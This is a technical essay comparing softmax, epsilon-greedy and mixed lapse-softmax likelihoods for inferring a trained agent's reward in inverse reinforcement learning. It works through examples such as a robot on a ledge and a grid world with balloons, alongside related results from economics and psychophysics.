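The theorem describes an observer with unlimited data and a free choice of reward. An observer can come close to unlimited data by running a simulated agent for long enough, but the free choice of reward matters more. Softmax can exactly reproduce an epsilon-greedy policy because some reward, usually an odd one, has the same gap between the best action and every other action. An observer who considers only a short list of goals at a fixed β has probably left that reward out, so the equation f(R′) = g(R*) has no solution on the list. Skalse and Abate show that their results carry over to restricted sets of rewards, but only if the model can reproduce the agent's policy using a reward from the set. Goal-recognition tasks like Baker and colleagues' maze, with its three marked places, use short lists of this kind.

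As data accumulate, such an observer settles on the candidate reward that gives the record the highest average log-likelihood, and the actions that are best under that reward can be the wrong ones. This happened with the robot on the ledge, which loses 1 by waiting or going back and 100 by stepping off. At β = 1, a reward that is equal for all three actions fitted the robot's record better than the true reward did, and more data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

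Estimating β fixes this failure, and it does so for every epsilon-greedy agent with ε below 1. At β = 0, every reward gives the same uniform policy as indifference. As β rises from zero, the average log-likelihood of the true reward in a given state changes at the rate

E[Q*] − mean Q* = (1 − ε)(max Q* − mean Q*)

where E averages over the agent's own choices and the mean weights all actions equally. The right side is positive wherever the actions differ in value, so some positive β makes the true reward fit better than indifference.

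No choice of β protects against every wrong candidate, though. Suppose the alternative to the true reward makes waiting worth 0.01 more than going forward, and going back and stepping off each worth 1 less than waiting. This reward gets the best action wrong, but it scores −0.91 nats per step against −1.17 for the true reward when the observer picks the best β for each, because it treats a fall as a small mistake. After enough steps, the observer would be nearly certain that the robot wants to stand still. The example is contrived, but the same thing can happen whenever an agent makes severe mistakes at random and the list of candidates includes a reward that does not penalise them.

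The case for softmax is therefore much stronger for an observer who fits a flexible reward, such as a neural network, than for one who chooses among a few named goals.

### Agents that never explore

People often run a trained agent with ε set to zero. The agent then gives most actions zero probability, so the theorem does not cover it, though Skalse and Abate expect their results to carry over in most cases.

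If the reward is flexible enough, the softmax model correctly identifies a deterministic agent's best action in each state the agent visits. The observer sees the same action every time in such a state, and raising that action's inferred value always improves the fit, so the model ranks it first. The size of the inferred gap is arbitrary, but the ranking does not depend on it. The observer can still go wrong when choosing from a short list of candidate rewards. Suppose an agent passes through two states equally often, its best action is better by 0.01 in each, and β = 1. The true reward has a log-likelihood of −1.38 nats over the two states. A reward that makes the right action better by 10 in one state and worse by 0.01 in the other has a log-likelihood of −0.70, so the observer would choose it over the true reward.

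The larger problem is that the agent does not visit some states. An agent that gives every action a positive probability eventually reaches every state, and Skalse and Abate rely on this in their proofs. A greedy agent, however, repeats a single path if it always starts from the same cell of a deterministic maze.

In the maze with ends L and R, a greedy agent rewarded only at R goes from S up to M and then right. An agent that gets 1 at R and 0.95 at L takes the same path, because at M it values a step right at 0.9 and a step left at 0.855. If they started next to L, the first agent would walk to R and the second would step into L. The two rewards therefore have different optimal policies but produce identical records from S. An observer who can start the agent in many different states can tell the rewards apart. Logs from normal operation are not enough to do this, and adding a small probability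 to the unseen actions does not help.

### Rankings and distances

Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax model is guaranteed to meet the stricter standard, recovering the true ranking of all policies, only if its sole error is in the temperature. The agent's temperature may differ from one reward to the next. But the guarantee does not generally cover epsilon-greedy agents, because an epsilon-greedy policy is not in general a softmax of the true Q* at any temperature.

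The inferred reward can rank imperfect controllers wrongly. For example, one controller for the robot on the ledge might wait on half of its steps and otherwise go forward, while a second goes forward except that it steps off once in every 100 steps. The first is better under the true reward, because it loses 0.5 per step and the second loses 1. But the reward that softmax recovers from the epsilon-greedy robot makes all mistakes equally bad, so under that reward the second controller loses only one-fiftieth as much as the first. An observer who used the inferred reward to choose between them would therefore pick the second, even though it steps off the ledge.

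In 2024, Skalse and Abate replaced the two standards with a distance between rewards. They first remove from each reward the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies in the given environment, then rescale what is left to length 1. The distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in reverse. Without the rescaling, doubling every reward could change the distance a lot even though the ranking stays the same.

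If the ledge is treated as a single decision that the robot makes repeatedly, the distance between its true reward and the one softmax recovers is 0.57. With one decision and four actions, the distance cannot exceed 0.58, because both rewards rank the same action highest. It approaches that limit when one action is terrible and the others are nearly tied, as on the ledge. If all mistakes are equally bad, the distance is zero. An observer can therefore judge the likely error from how unequal the agent's possible mistakes are.

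Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic about IRL as a whole, concluding that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". They base this partly on a theorem about nearly indifferent agents, whose policies look alike even when their preferences are opposite. Because of such agents, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by any distance below 1. An epsilon-greedy policy usually differs from the softmax policy by more than a tiny amount, so this result is less relevant to the choice of noise model than to sampling error, which slightly distorts any policy estimated from a finite record.

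Two further theorems concern the observer's other assumptions. If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach any value below 0.5, corresponding to an angle of up to 60 degrees between them. This requires only that actions affect what happens next in the environment. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to actions.

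For the discount factor, these theorems apply to any noise model that is unaffected by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state, and never changes the ranking of policies. For the environment, they apply to any noise model that is unaffected by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Neither operation changes which action is best or by how much, so the theorems apply to both the epsilon-greedy and softmax likelihoods and give no reason to prefer either. They suggest that an observer of a trained agent should look up the discount factor in the training code before worrying about the noise.

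In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will ever remove misspecification completely, "except possibly in very narrow domains". They are thinking of human preferences, where a tolerant model is valuable because nobody can write down the correct one. Modelling a trained agent whose action rule is in its source code is arguably one of the narrow domains, and tolerance is less valuable there.

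### What greedy behaviour can reveal

Defenders of softmax can fairly reply to the complaint about rankings that the record never contained the missing information. An epsilon-greedy policy depends on Q* only through the set of best actions in each state, so two rewards with the same best actions yield the same policy and give every possible record the same probability. They can't be distinguished from the record under any noise model, even the correct one, which is why the epsilon-greedy likelihood produced a tie on the ledge.

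*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that are still learning. It considers two kinds of learner, both of which act repeatedly and receive rewards. A predictor sees only the learner's actions and has to guess the reward at every step.

The first kind is a no-regret learner. Its regret is the total reward it has missed by not playing optimally from the start, and "no-regret" means its average regret per step shrinks to zero. To find the best action, the predictor can simply guess that it is the last one the learner took. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most the learner's regret plus 1. With several states, the predictor remembers the learner's last action in each, and the bound becomes the regret plus the number of states.

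The predictor cannot recover the sizes of the rewards from the learner's actions. Suppose there are four actions and the learner always takes the first. It has no regret whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) or all 0.25. At every step, the predictor's guess must differ from one of these two sets of rewards by at least half the distance between them, so its total error grows in proportion to time. Fixing the sum of the rewards in advance would not help, because both sets sum to 1.

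The other kind of learner chooses by softmax, using value estimates that converge to the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the predictor can recover the sizes of the rewards by taking the logarithms of the observed action frequencies and dividing by β. The average error shrinks to zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough and no action's probability gets too close to zero. The predictor needs β and the sum of the rewards as inputs. They conjecture corresponding guarantees for finding a softmax learner's best action but have not proved them.

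An agent with a constant exploration rate is not a no-regret learner, because it keeps losing reward to its random moves. With rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and ε = 0.1, it loses 0.075 per step on average, or 75 over 1,000 steps. If ε instead falls in proportion to 1/t, the total reward lost to exploration grows only like ln t, and the agent is no-regret as long as its greedy choice also settles on the best action quickly enough. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε to 0.1 and then held it there, so their agent is not a no-regret learner.

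The conclusion about magnitudes also holds for a constant ε, but it needs a slightly different example, because an indifferent agent that shared ties equally would act uniformly and so reveal its indifference. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have the same best action and the same sum, and they produce identical behaviour. To find the best action, guessing the agent's most frequent action works better than guessing its last one, which is wrong 7.5% of the time.

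### Carrying the reward to a new environment

This reply shows that, in a single environment, a better model would find nothing about magnitudes that softmax misses. The remaining objection is that softmax supplies magnitudes anyway. The strategy that recovers a softmax learner's rewards returns the same gap for every mistake when applied to the robot on the ledge, and the observer gets no warning that the gap does not measure the stakes.

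The false magnitudes do no harm while the robot stays on the ledge. But suppose it reaches a gate that will open after three steps of waiting. It could instead step off the ledge, and someone would carry it to the far side of the gate. The true penalty is 3 for waiting and 100 for falling, so the robot waits. Under the inferred reward, the penalty for waiting three steps is three times the penalty for falling, so the observer predicts that the robot will step off.

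The noise model alone does not explain this kind of failure. Skalse and Abate show that, even without misspecification, none of the three standard models guarantees that an inferred reward will have the right optimal policies once the discount factor or the environment's dynamics change. A change of starting state is the only change that does not cause this problem.

The usual remedy is to watch the agent in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have an observer choose the environments where watching an expert should give the most new information about the reward. Their simulated experts follow the maximum causal entropy model exactly, at an inverse temperature that the observer knows. In one experiment, they learned rewards from 100 demonstrations and tested them in 1,000 new environments.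 When the training environments were highly varied, the reward learned with active choice and no warm-up phase lost 0.13 in the worst case. A reward learned in just one of those environments lost 0.24, more than the 0.20 lost by a policy copied directly from the expert in one environment. So a reward learned in one environment can transfer poorly even when the noise model is exactly right.

Villin and colleagues exclude deterministic experts from their framework because their theory relies on the expert's softmax-like randomness to identify the reward. They note that a very high inverse temperature could approximate such an expert, but the constants in their error bounds then grow. They do allow some misspecification, in that the expert may act on a reward slightly different from the true one, as long as that same reward explains its behaviour in every environment. A wrong temperature satisfies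 this condition because it only rescales the reward. An epsilon-greedy agent generally does not, because the reward that lets softmax reproduce its behaviour favours the greedy action, which changes from one environment to the next.

Ties between equally good moves can also mislead the observer here. In a set of random mazes, the active method often chose ones with every goal walled off. The expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding. A greedy agent with a fixed rule for ties would make the same move every time in such a maze, and an observer using this method would wrongly infer that the agent preferred that move.

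Observing an agent in several environments can reveal reward magnitudes even when the agent is greedy, because its best action changes as the stakes change. Villin and colleagues cite work by Amin, Jiang and Singh, who showed that an observer who can set the tasks and see the expert's policy in each can identify the reward. For example, if a robot waits at a gate when the penalty for waiting is 50, and jumps when it is 150, then its penalty for a fall is somewhere between the two. When the observer pools environments, the best actions therefore contain evidence about magnitudes, which a wrong noise model can distort. This weakens the defenders' reply that greedy behaviour reveals only the best actions.

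Suppose the robot visits three places equally often and has two options in each, one of which is to fall. On the ledge, the other option is to go forward, which has no penalty. At the two gates, the other option is to wait, which has a penalty of 50 at the first gate and 150 at the second. The true penalty for a fall is 100 and ε = 0.1, so the robot goes forward on the ledge, waits at the first gate and falls at the second, each 95% of the time. The observer knows everything except the penalty for a fall.

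With softmax at β = 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that cost is 52.9. Every random fall on the ledge counts as evidence that the cost is low, which pulls the estimate down until the robot's choices at the first gate keep it from dropping further. The observer would then wrongly predict that the robot will jump at a gate where waiting costs 70.

If the observer also estimates β, the result is much better, with a β of about 0.047 and a fall cost of about 95. This supports using softmax with a fitted temperature, but some of the accuracy is luck, because the true cost lies midway between the two gates and the estimate tends to land near the middle. With gates at 90 and 190, the robot makes the same choices and the same procedure returns about 134, although the robot's behaviour is equally consistent with any cost between 90 and 190.

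## The case for an epsilon-greedy likelihood

When waiting cost 90 at one gate and 190 at another, an observer who used softmax estimated the robot's cost of falling at about 134. The epsilon-greedy likelihood gives a range from 90 to 190, which is all the robot's choices support, because the best action at each gate is the same throughout that range. If the robot has visited each gate 100 times and made the same choice on 95 of those visits, any cost outside the range fits worse than one inside it by at least 90 × ln 19 = 265 nats.

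The main advantage of modelling the agent's actual rule is that the answer is no more precise than the evidence supports. If an epsilon-greedy program produced the moves, its likelihood is the correct one, and no other noise model can yield more information about the reward from the same record. The drawbacks are mostly practical. The likelihood depends only on which actions are best, so the observer has to identify those exactly, and common optimisation methods cannot maximise it.

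### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) worked out the approach in the most detail in *Agents and Devices*, though they were asking a different question: when is a system better described as an agent with a goal than as a device that simply reacts to its inputs? The distinction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose borderline case is the thermostat. One can say that it switches on the heating below a set temperature or that it tries to keep the room near that temperature, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

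To decide between the device and agent descriptions, Orseau and colleagues compute the probability of the observed moves under a mixture of many possible devices and under a mixture of agents with different goals, then apply Bayes' rule from even odds. The agent half is Bayesian IRL, so it needs a noise model. They chose epsilon-greedy because it was simple and still popular in reinforcement learning research. Their choice is thus based partly on how people build agents, whereas the axioms behind softmax describe how an agent ought to choose.

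If K of the |A| actions in a state tie for best under a candidate goal, their likelihood gives

- (1 − ε)/K to each best action,
- ε/(|A| − K) to every other action.

The paper mentions in a footnote that this rule differs slightly from the usual one, because the random pick is never a best action. With four actions and a single best one, the usual rule at ε = 0.1 gives the best action a probability of 0.925, which the changed rule matches at ε = 0.075. The change therefore makes the model no less realistic as long as the number of best actions is the same in every state. It is meant to let the observer handle an unknown ε algebraically.

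### Integrating out the exploration rate

An observer who has the agent's code can read off ε. Otherwise it is one more unknown, and a Bayesian averages the likelihood over its possible values. Suppose the record has T moves, of which n are best under the goal in question. With the changed definition, ε enters the likelihood only through the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ ε^(T−n). Under a uniform prior on ε, the average of this factor is a standard integral:

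∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ⁿ ε^(T−n) dε = 1/(T + 1) ÷ C(T, n)

where C(T, n) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose which n of the T moves are the best ones. The formula has a simple reading. When every ε is equally likely in advance, so is every count of best moves from 0 to T, which gives the 1/(T + 1). The binomial coefficient then divides that probability equally among all the orders in which the good and bad moves could have come. To get the full likelihood, the observer multiplies by 1/K for each best move and by 1/(|A| − K) for each other move.

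Take a record of 20 moves with four actions and one best action each time, and suppose 18 of the moves are best under some goal. The two mistakes contribute 1/3 each, so the probability of the record is

(1/3)² × 1/21 × 1/190 = 1/35,910

or 10.5 nats below certainty. Pure chance would give (1/4)²⁰, which is 27.7 nats below. The best single value of ε for this record is 0.1, and an observer who had known it in advance would have scored 8.7 nats, so not knowing ε costs 1.8 nats. This cost can never exceed ln(T + 1), which is 3.0 nats for 20 moves and only 6.9 for 1,000.

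Not knowing ε matters more when the observer compares goals. Suppose only 12 of the 20 moves are best under a rival goal. With ε fixed at 0.1, the first goal leads by 19.8 nats. With ε integrated out, it leads by 13.1 nats, or odds of about 480,000 to 1, because a higher exploration rate can account for the eight moves that are not best under the rival. The first goal ranks higher either way. When each state has one best action and ε is fixed low enough to make that action the most likely, goals rank by how many of the agent's moves are best under them. The exploration rate then affects only how confident the observer should be in the ranking.

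Under the changed definition with four actions, a rate above 0.75 makes the best action less likely than each of the others, so a quarter of the uniform prior describes agents that avoid their own goal. If none of the 20 moves is best under a given goal, the formula gives 25.0 nats, which is better than chance. Consistently walking away from a balloon therefore counts as weak evidence of wanting it. An observer can prevent this by allowing only rates below 0.75, but must then compute the integral numerically.

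Fixing ε at a guess also works if the guess is too high. Melo and Lopes prove this in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an observer who chooses which states to ask about and whose candidate rewards each have one best action per state. If the observer never underestimates the probability of a mistake, its chance of settling on the wrong candidate shrinks to zero. That chance shrinks exponentially if the observer strictly overestimates the probability of a mistake, the available questions are informative enough, and any two states are connected by a chain of states in which at most one candidate's best action changes at each link.

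Their bound gives a rough estimate of how many answers the observer needs. Suppose the agent has four actions and ε = 0.1 by the usual definition, but the observer assumes 0.2. In the more favourable cases, the observer then needs about 98 answers to pick the right reward out of 1,000 with 99% confidence. The theorem does not help an observer who considers every possible policy because, as Melo and Lopes point out, answers in one state then give no information about the others, and the observer has to sample every state.

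### Balloons in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moves through a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a candidate goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. A device's only inputs are the kind of cell in front of it and its last move, which makes 24 possible situations. A deterministic device is a table that assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are about 10¹⁴ such devices. Devices may also deviate at random from their tables.

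The results are negative log-likelihoods in nats, so the lower number marks the better description.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The circling path was classified as a device, because running in circles is easier to describe as a reaction than as a search for a balloon. A path that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. The direct route favours the agent description by 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1. For the random path, both descriptions do slightly worse than pure chance, which would score 138.6, and the device description fits slightly better than the agent description.

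The third path is the most informative about the noise model. Each move in the wrong direction adds two moves to a route and each bump into a wall adds one, so between 15 and 30 of the 66 moves were mistakes. The agent description still has an advantage of 11.49 nats, which is larger than on the direct route. A fixed ε of 0.05 would have penalized this path severely, but integrating over ε allows for an error-prone agent without assuming one in advance.

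Independent random mistakes are the wrong explanation for another path, in which the triangle heads for one balloon but turns round before reaching it and goes to another. With a single goal for the whole path, the agent description scores 92.14, worse than the device's 64.49, because a long run of moves in the wrong direction is a very unlikely series of random picks. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the agent's score improved to 30.30. Baker and colleagues had needed a similar allowance in their model of human observers. The switching calculation does not combine well with the integral over ε, so Orseau and colleagues replaced the integral with an average over 50 evenly spaced values, which takes about 50 times as much computation.

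These results only modestly support epsilon-greedy. The experimenters steered the triangle by hand, so no path came from a trained agent, and the observer had only four goals to consider. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which studies the same question in more complex environments, points out that the original tests used only small grid worlds. Orseau and colleagues also compared agents with devices but never compared epsilon-greedy with softmax, so a softmax likelihood might well have led to the same conclusions.

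### Near-misses

Under the epsilon-greedy likelihood, an action that is almost the best for a goal is no more evidence for that goal than a much worse action would be. This looks like a waste of evidence to someone used to judging people's goals from their actions.

An epsilon-greedy likelihood ignores the size of a mistake. This loses no information about the goal if the agent is epsilon-greedy and knows its action values, because such an agent makes its mistakes at random, regardless of their size.

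An epsilon-greedy likelihood can favor the wrong goal when the agent's greedy choice is slightly off, as can happen with a network that has learned the wrong values. Suppose that, under the true goal, 8 of an agent's 20 moves are best and each of the other 12 loses only 0.01. Under a rival goal, 10 moves are best and each of the other 10 loses 100. With four actions, one of them best each time, and ε integrated out, the rival goal fits better by 1.8 nats, or odds of about 6 to 1, though hardly anyone looking at the values would prefer it. An observer who adopts the agent's action rule therefore also has to believe that the agent ranks its actions correctly under its true goal.

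### Jumps in the likelihood

The likelihood changes abruptly when a different action becomes the best one. Suppose the reward is 1 at R and an unknown amount x at L, and the observer has seen the agent leave the middle cell to the right 19 times and to the left once. With ε = 0.1 by the usual definition, the log-likelihood is −5.2 nats for every x below 1 and −70.2 nats for every x above 1.

This makes the result very sensitive to planning errors. If the true x is 0.99, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.891. An observer that overestimates the value of stepping left by 0.01 will rank left above right and lower the likelihood of the true reward by 65 nats. Under softmax with β = 10, the same error lowers it by about 0.65 nats. In a small grid world, the observer can compute the values almost exactly. For a video game, it has to estimate them with its own network, and errors larger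 than the gap between two good actions are common.

The flat stretches are a problem for gradient methods, which improve a reward by following the slope of the likelihood. Here the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2022), which infers rewards in very large groups of agents, therefore replaces the greedy policy with a Boltzmann policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on the work of Orseau and colleagues but derives its behaviour model from maximum entropy. It lists as one advantage that its algorithms can use differentiable families of goals, which may let them scale to deep networks.

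*Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that even a softmax likelihood is not differentiable everywhere in the reward, because Q* contains a maximum over later actions. But at rewards where the best later action changes, Q* is still continuous and only its slope jumps, so a gradient method usually still has a direction to follow.

A defender of the epsilon-greedy likelihood can answer that its jump matches how the agent behaves. An agent that gets 0.99 at L nearly always goes right, and one that gets 1.01 nearly always goes left, so a smooth likelihood misdescribes both. The jump also makes small preferences visible in the agent's choices. Skalse and Abate's theorem about nearly indifferent agents assumes that the policy changes continuously with the reward, which is not true of an epsilon-greedy policy.

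The computational problem remains, but it is easy to avoid when the list of goals is short. Orseau and colleagues solve the planning problem once for each balloon and compare the scores, which requires no gradient. For a flexible reward, the observer can use softmax to guide the search and the epsilon-greedy likelihood to score the rewards it finds. If the observer knows roughly how large its planning errors are, it can also average the likelihood over them, so that two actions too close to call split the greedy action's probability. I expect this to remove most of the sensitivity in the example, but it requires a realistic estimate of the planner's error.

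### Ties

Orseau and colleagues' likelihood splits the greedy probability equally between two equally good moves, which does not fit a program that breaks ties by a fixed rule. Suppose such an agent starts in the bottom left corner of an open room, wants to reach the top right, and begins with eight moves up. Each move has probability (1 − ε)/2 under the true goal. If the observer is also considering the top left corner, up is the only best move for that goal and has probability 1 − ε. After eight moves, the odds favour the wrong corner by 2⁸ = 256 to 1. The odds shift back once the agent turns right, but an observer whose record stops earlier would be misled.

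Melo and Lopes handle ties by checking only whether the agent's move was among the best ones, without dividing the probability by their number. The two corners are then equally likely after eight moves. However, this method penalizes goals with many ties too little. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action best, so no move can count against it, and the observer has to exclude it from the candidates. Melo and Lopes acknowledge that their updates eliminate candidates more slowly and that allowing ties makes it easier to find cases where their bounds are uninformative.

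The changed definition of epsilon-greedy is also incomplete when all the actions in a state are equally good. No actions are left for the random pick, so the probabilities add up to 1 − ε instead of 1. The observer should then give each action a probability of 1/|A|. Computed values also carry rounding errors, so the program needs a tolerance for deciding when two of them are equal.

### Constant and costly mistakes in economics and game theory

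Economists have had much the same argument about people. In a typical experiment, subjects choose between pairs of lotteries, and researchers test which theory of choice under risk fits those choices best. No theory fits every choice, so researchers must also model mistakes. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, compared theories on 23 data sets, assuming that a subject chooses against their true preference with a fixed probability, whatever the lotteries. With two options, this is the epsilon-greedy likelihood. John Hey and Chris Orme proposed the main alternative in the same year. They assumed that subjects misjudge the difference in value between the lotteries by a normally distributed amount, which makes mistakes rarer when the true difference is larger.

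In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) fitted both accounts to 80 subjects who had each answered the same 100 questions twice. They showed that maximising the constant-error model's likelihood amounts to minimising the number of wrong predictions. Because the function to maximise is a series of steps, standard software failed, so they used simulated annealing, a random search that may not find the maximum.

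Neither account was clearly better. On the combined answers, a statistical test favoured value-sensitive errors for 32 subjects and constant errors for 21, while chance alone would have produced about four significant results. Which account fitted better also depended on the theory of preferences. With expected utility, value-sensitive errors fitted 46 of the 80 subjects better, but with one version of rank-dependent utility, in which people distort probabilities, constant errors fitted 48 better. Carbone and Hey warn that the searches for the right error model and the right preferences may not be independent. The same is true in IRL, where a wrong noise model can make an incorrect reward function appear correct.

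Later experiments found less support for constant errors. In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) gave subjects each problem twice and found that the constant-error model generally performed poorly. The value-sensitive model, however, predicted too many choices of plainly inferior options. In *The gradual nature of economic errors*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022) removed the uncertainty about preferences by using tasks with objectively correct answers. Error rates still rose gradually as the expected values of the options came closer together.

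Game theorists faced the question when they asked which equilibria would survive small mistakes. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, allows players to make small mistakes and places no condition on which mistakes are more likely. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed a stricter test, proper equilibrium, which requires mistakes that lose more payoff to be much rarer than those that lose less. With actions worth 10, 9 and 0, an epsilon-greedy player mistakenly chooses 9 and 0 equally often, however small ε becomes. This satisfies Selten's condition but violates Myerson's. A softmax player satisfies both, because the probability of choosing 0 divided by the probability of choosing 9 goes to zero as β grows.

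Selten and Myerson studied the limit in which the probability of a mistake goes to zero. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) kept that probability at a realistic level and fitted the model to experiments. In the most common version of the model, each player chooses by softmax and expects the others to do so too. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) defends the assumption that players make a mistake less often when they would lose more by it. Its evidence comes from the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Standard theory predicts that the first player will take immediately, but fewer than 10% do in the laboratory. When the potential payoffs are thousands of dollars, players take more often, though still far less often than the theory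 predicts.

The evidence therefore leans towards the view that people's mistakes depend on how much they lose by them, but this does not transfer to an epsilon-greedy agent. Carbone and Hey call errors that arise independently of the decision-maker's behaviour "singularly uninteresting", and they observe that economists and some psychologists would expect higher payoffs to make mistakes rarer. Higher payoffs do not change how often an epsilon-greedy agent chooses at random. Even for people, constant errors may play a smaller part. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) got their best fit by letting preferences vary at random and adding a constant chance of a mistake.

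## The case for mixing softmax with uniform lapses

An observer of a trained agent can also add a constant chance of a mistake to a value-sensitive model, by assuming that the agent usually chooses by softmax but sometimes lapses and picks an action uniformly at random:

P(a | s) = (1 − λ) × softmax(a | s) + λ/|A|

The lapse rate λ is the probability of picking an action uniformly at random. At λ = 0 the model is plain softmax. As β grows without limit, the softmax part always takes the best action, and the mixture becomes the epsilon-greedy likelihood with λ as the exploration rate. An observer who fits both λ and β to the recorded choices therefore doesn't have to assume either model in advance, and the best fit may lie between them.

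### What the floor changes

Under the mixture, every action has a probability of at least λ/|A|, so no single action can lower the log-likelihood by more than ln(|A|/λ) nats. With λ = 0.1, the cap is 3.69 nats for four actions and 5.19 for 18. If softmax alone gives one of four actions a probability of 1, the mixture gives it 0.925, which lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.08 nats when that action is taken.

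For the robot on the ledge, with β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the log-likelihood of the true reward improves from −124.1 to −29.3 nats. The reward under which the robot does not mind falling gets −34.4 and indifference still gets −55.5, so the true reward moves from last place to first. Its lead of 5.1 nats over the second-place reward comes entirely from fixing β at 1, so the observer should not read much into it. If the observer fits β too, these two rewards both reach −14.0 and tie, as they do under the epsilon-greedy likelihood.

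The mixture does better than the epsilon-greedy likelihood when the agent's greedy choice is slightly off, because the softmax part accounts for small errors and only large ones have to be lapses. In the earlier record of 20 moves, the true goal implied 12 mistakes that each lose 0.01 and the rival goal implied 10 that each lose 100, yet the epsilon-greedy likelihood favoured the rival. Suppose that, under the true goal, each state has one action that loses 0.01 and two that lose 100, and that under the rival every action except the best loses 100. With β = 10 and λ = 0.1, the mixture favours the true goal by about 23 nats. The margin is still 11 nats if the observer fits λ separately for each goal.

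### How the fit discounts outliers

The mixture is smooth in the action values, so an observer can fit it by gradient methods wherever softmax allows them. Write p for the softmax probability of the observed action and θ for a parameter of the reward. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture gives

∂ ln P / ∂θ = w × ∂ ln p / ∂θ, where w = (1 − λ)p / [(1 − λ)p + λ/|A|]

By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the action was not a lapse, given the current reward estimate. Each action's influence on the estimate is therefore its influence under softmax multiplied by w. On the ledge, under the true reward, w is 0.95 for a step forward, 0.88 for a wait and about 10⁻⁴² for a fall.

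With two actions, β = 1 and λ = 0.1, the effect of one apparent mistake on the estimated gap between the actions changes with the gap's size as follows.

| Value the action seems to lose | Pull under softmax | Pull under the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

Under softmax, the worst outliers pull hardest. Under the mixture, the pull first grows with the apparent loss and then fades to almost nothing.

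Giving gross mistakes little weight can stall the search for the reward. If the observer starts from a badly wrong reward, the agent's deliberate choices look like gross mistakes, their weights are close to zero, and the estimate hardly moves. The likelihood can have several local maxima for the same reason. Starting with a low β, at which no choice looks impossible, and raising it gradually should help. Trying several starting points should also help.

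### Lapses in psychophysics

The idea is much older than deep reinforcement learning. Psychophysicists measure how a person's accuracy rises with the strength of a stimulus, and people sometimes blink or press the wrong button however strong it is. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) illustrates how much one such error can matter. A participant in a two-choice visual detection task completes six blocks of trials. At the strongest stimulus, the participant gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrongly. In a fit that assumes no lapses, that one trial cuts the slope of the accuracy curve from 1.045 to 0.560. When the fit also estimates a lapse rate, the slope is 1.062.

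They then simulated participants with known lapse rates of up to 5%, in experiments of 120 to 960 trials. Fits that assumed no lapses underestimated the slope by as much as 30%. More trials made this worse in practice, because the bias stayed the same while the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Fits with a free lapse rate were essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials. Fixing the lapse rate at a guess worked only if the guess was within about 0.01 of the true rate.

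The slope plays the part of β here, and a strong stimulus that of a large action gap. The estimated lapse rate itself was poor, because lapses are rare and most of them are hidden among ordinary errors on weak stimuli. It also tends to vary together with the slope, so Wichmann and Hill restricted it to values below 0.06. (Their rate counts only wrong answers. It is half of λ if a participant who lapses guesses between two options.)

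### Telling β and λ apart

An observer can separate the two parameters if the agent faces both small and large gaps. Suppose an agent has two actions per state, lapses 10% of the time and otherwise follows softmax with β = 1. It errs on 29.2% of its choices when the gap is 1, and on 5% when the gap is 100. Softmax errors almost never happen at the large gap, so the 5% must come from lapses, which gives λ = 0.1. The remaining errors at the small gap then determine β. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 errs 5% of the time at both gaps, which no β in plain softmax can match. The mixture matches it with λ = 0.1 and a very large β.

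If every gap were 1, the observer would have only the figure of 29.2%, and many pairs of values explain it. An agent with β = 0.89 that never lapses errs this often, and so does a greedy agent that picks at random 58% of the time. If all the gaps are large, the errors reveal λ and show only that β is not small. If all the gaps are tiny compared with 1/β, the error rate is approximately

1/2 − (1 − λ)β × gap/4

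and only the product (1 − λ)β affects the behaviour.

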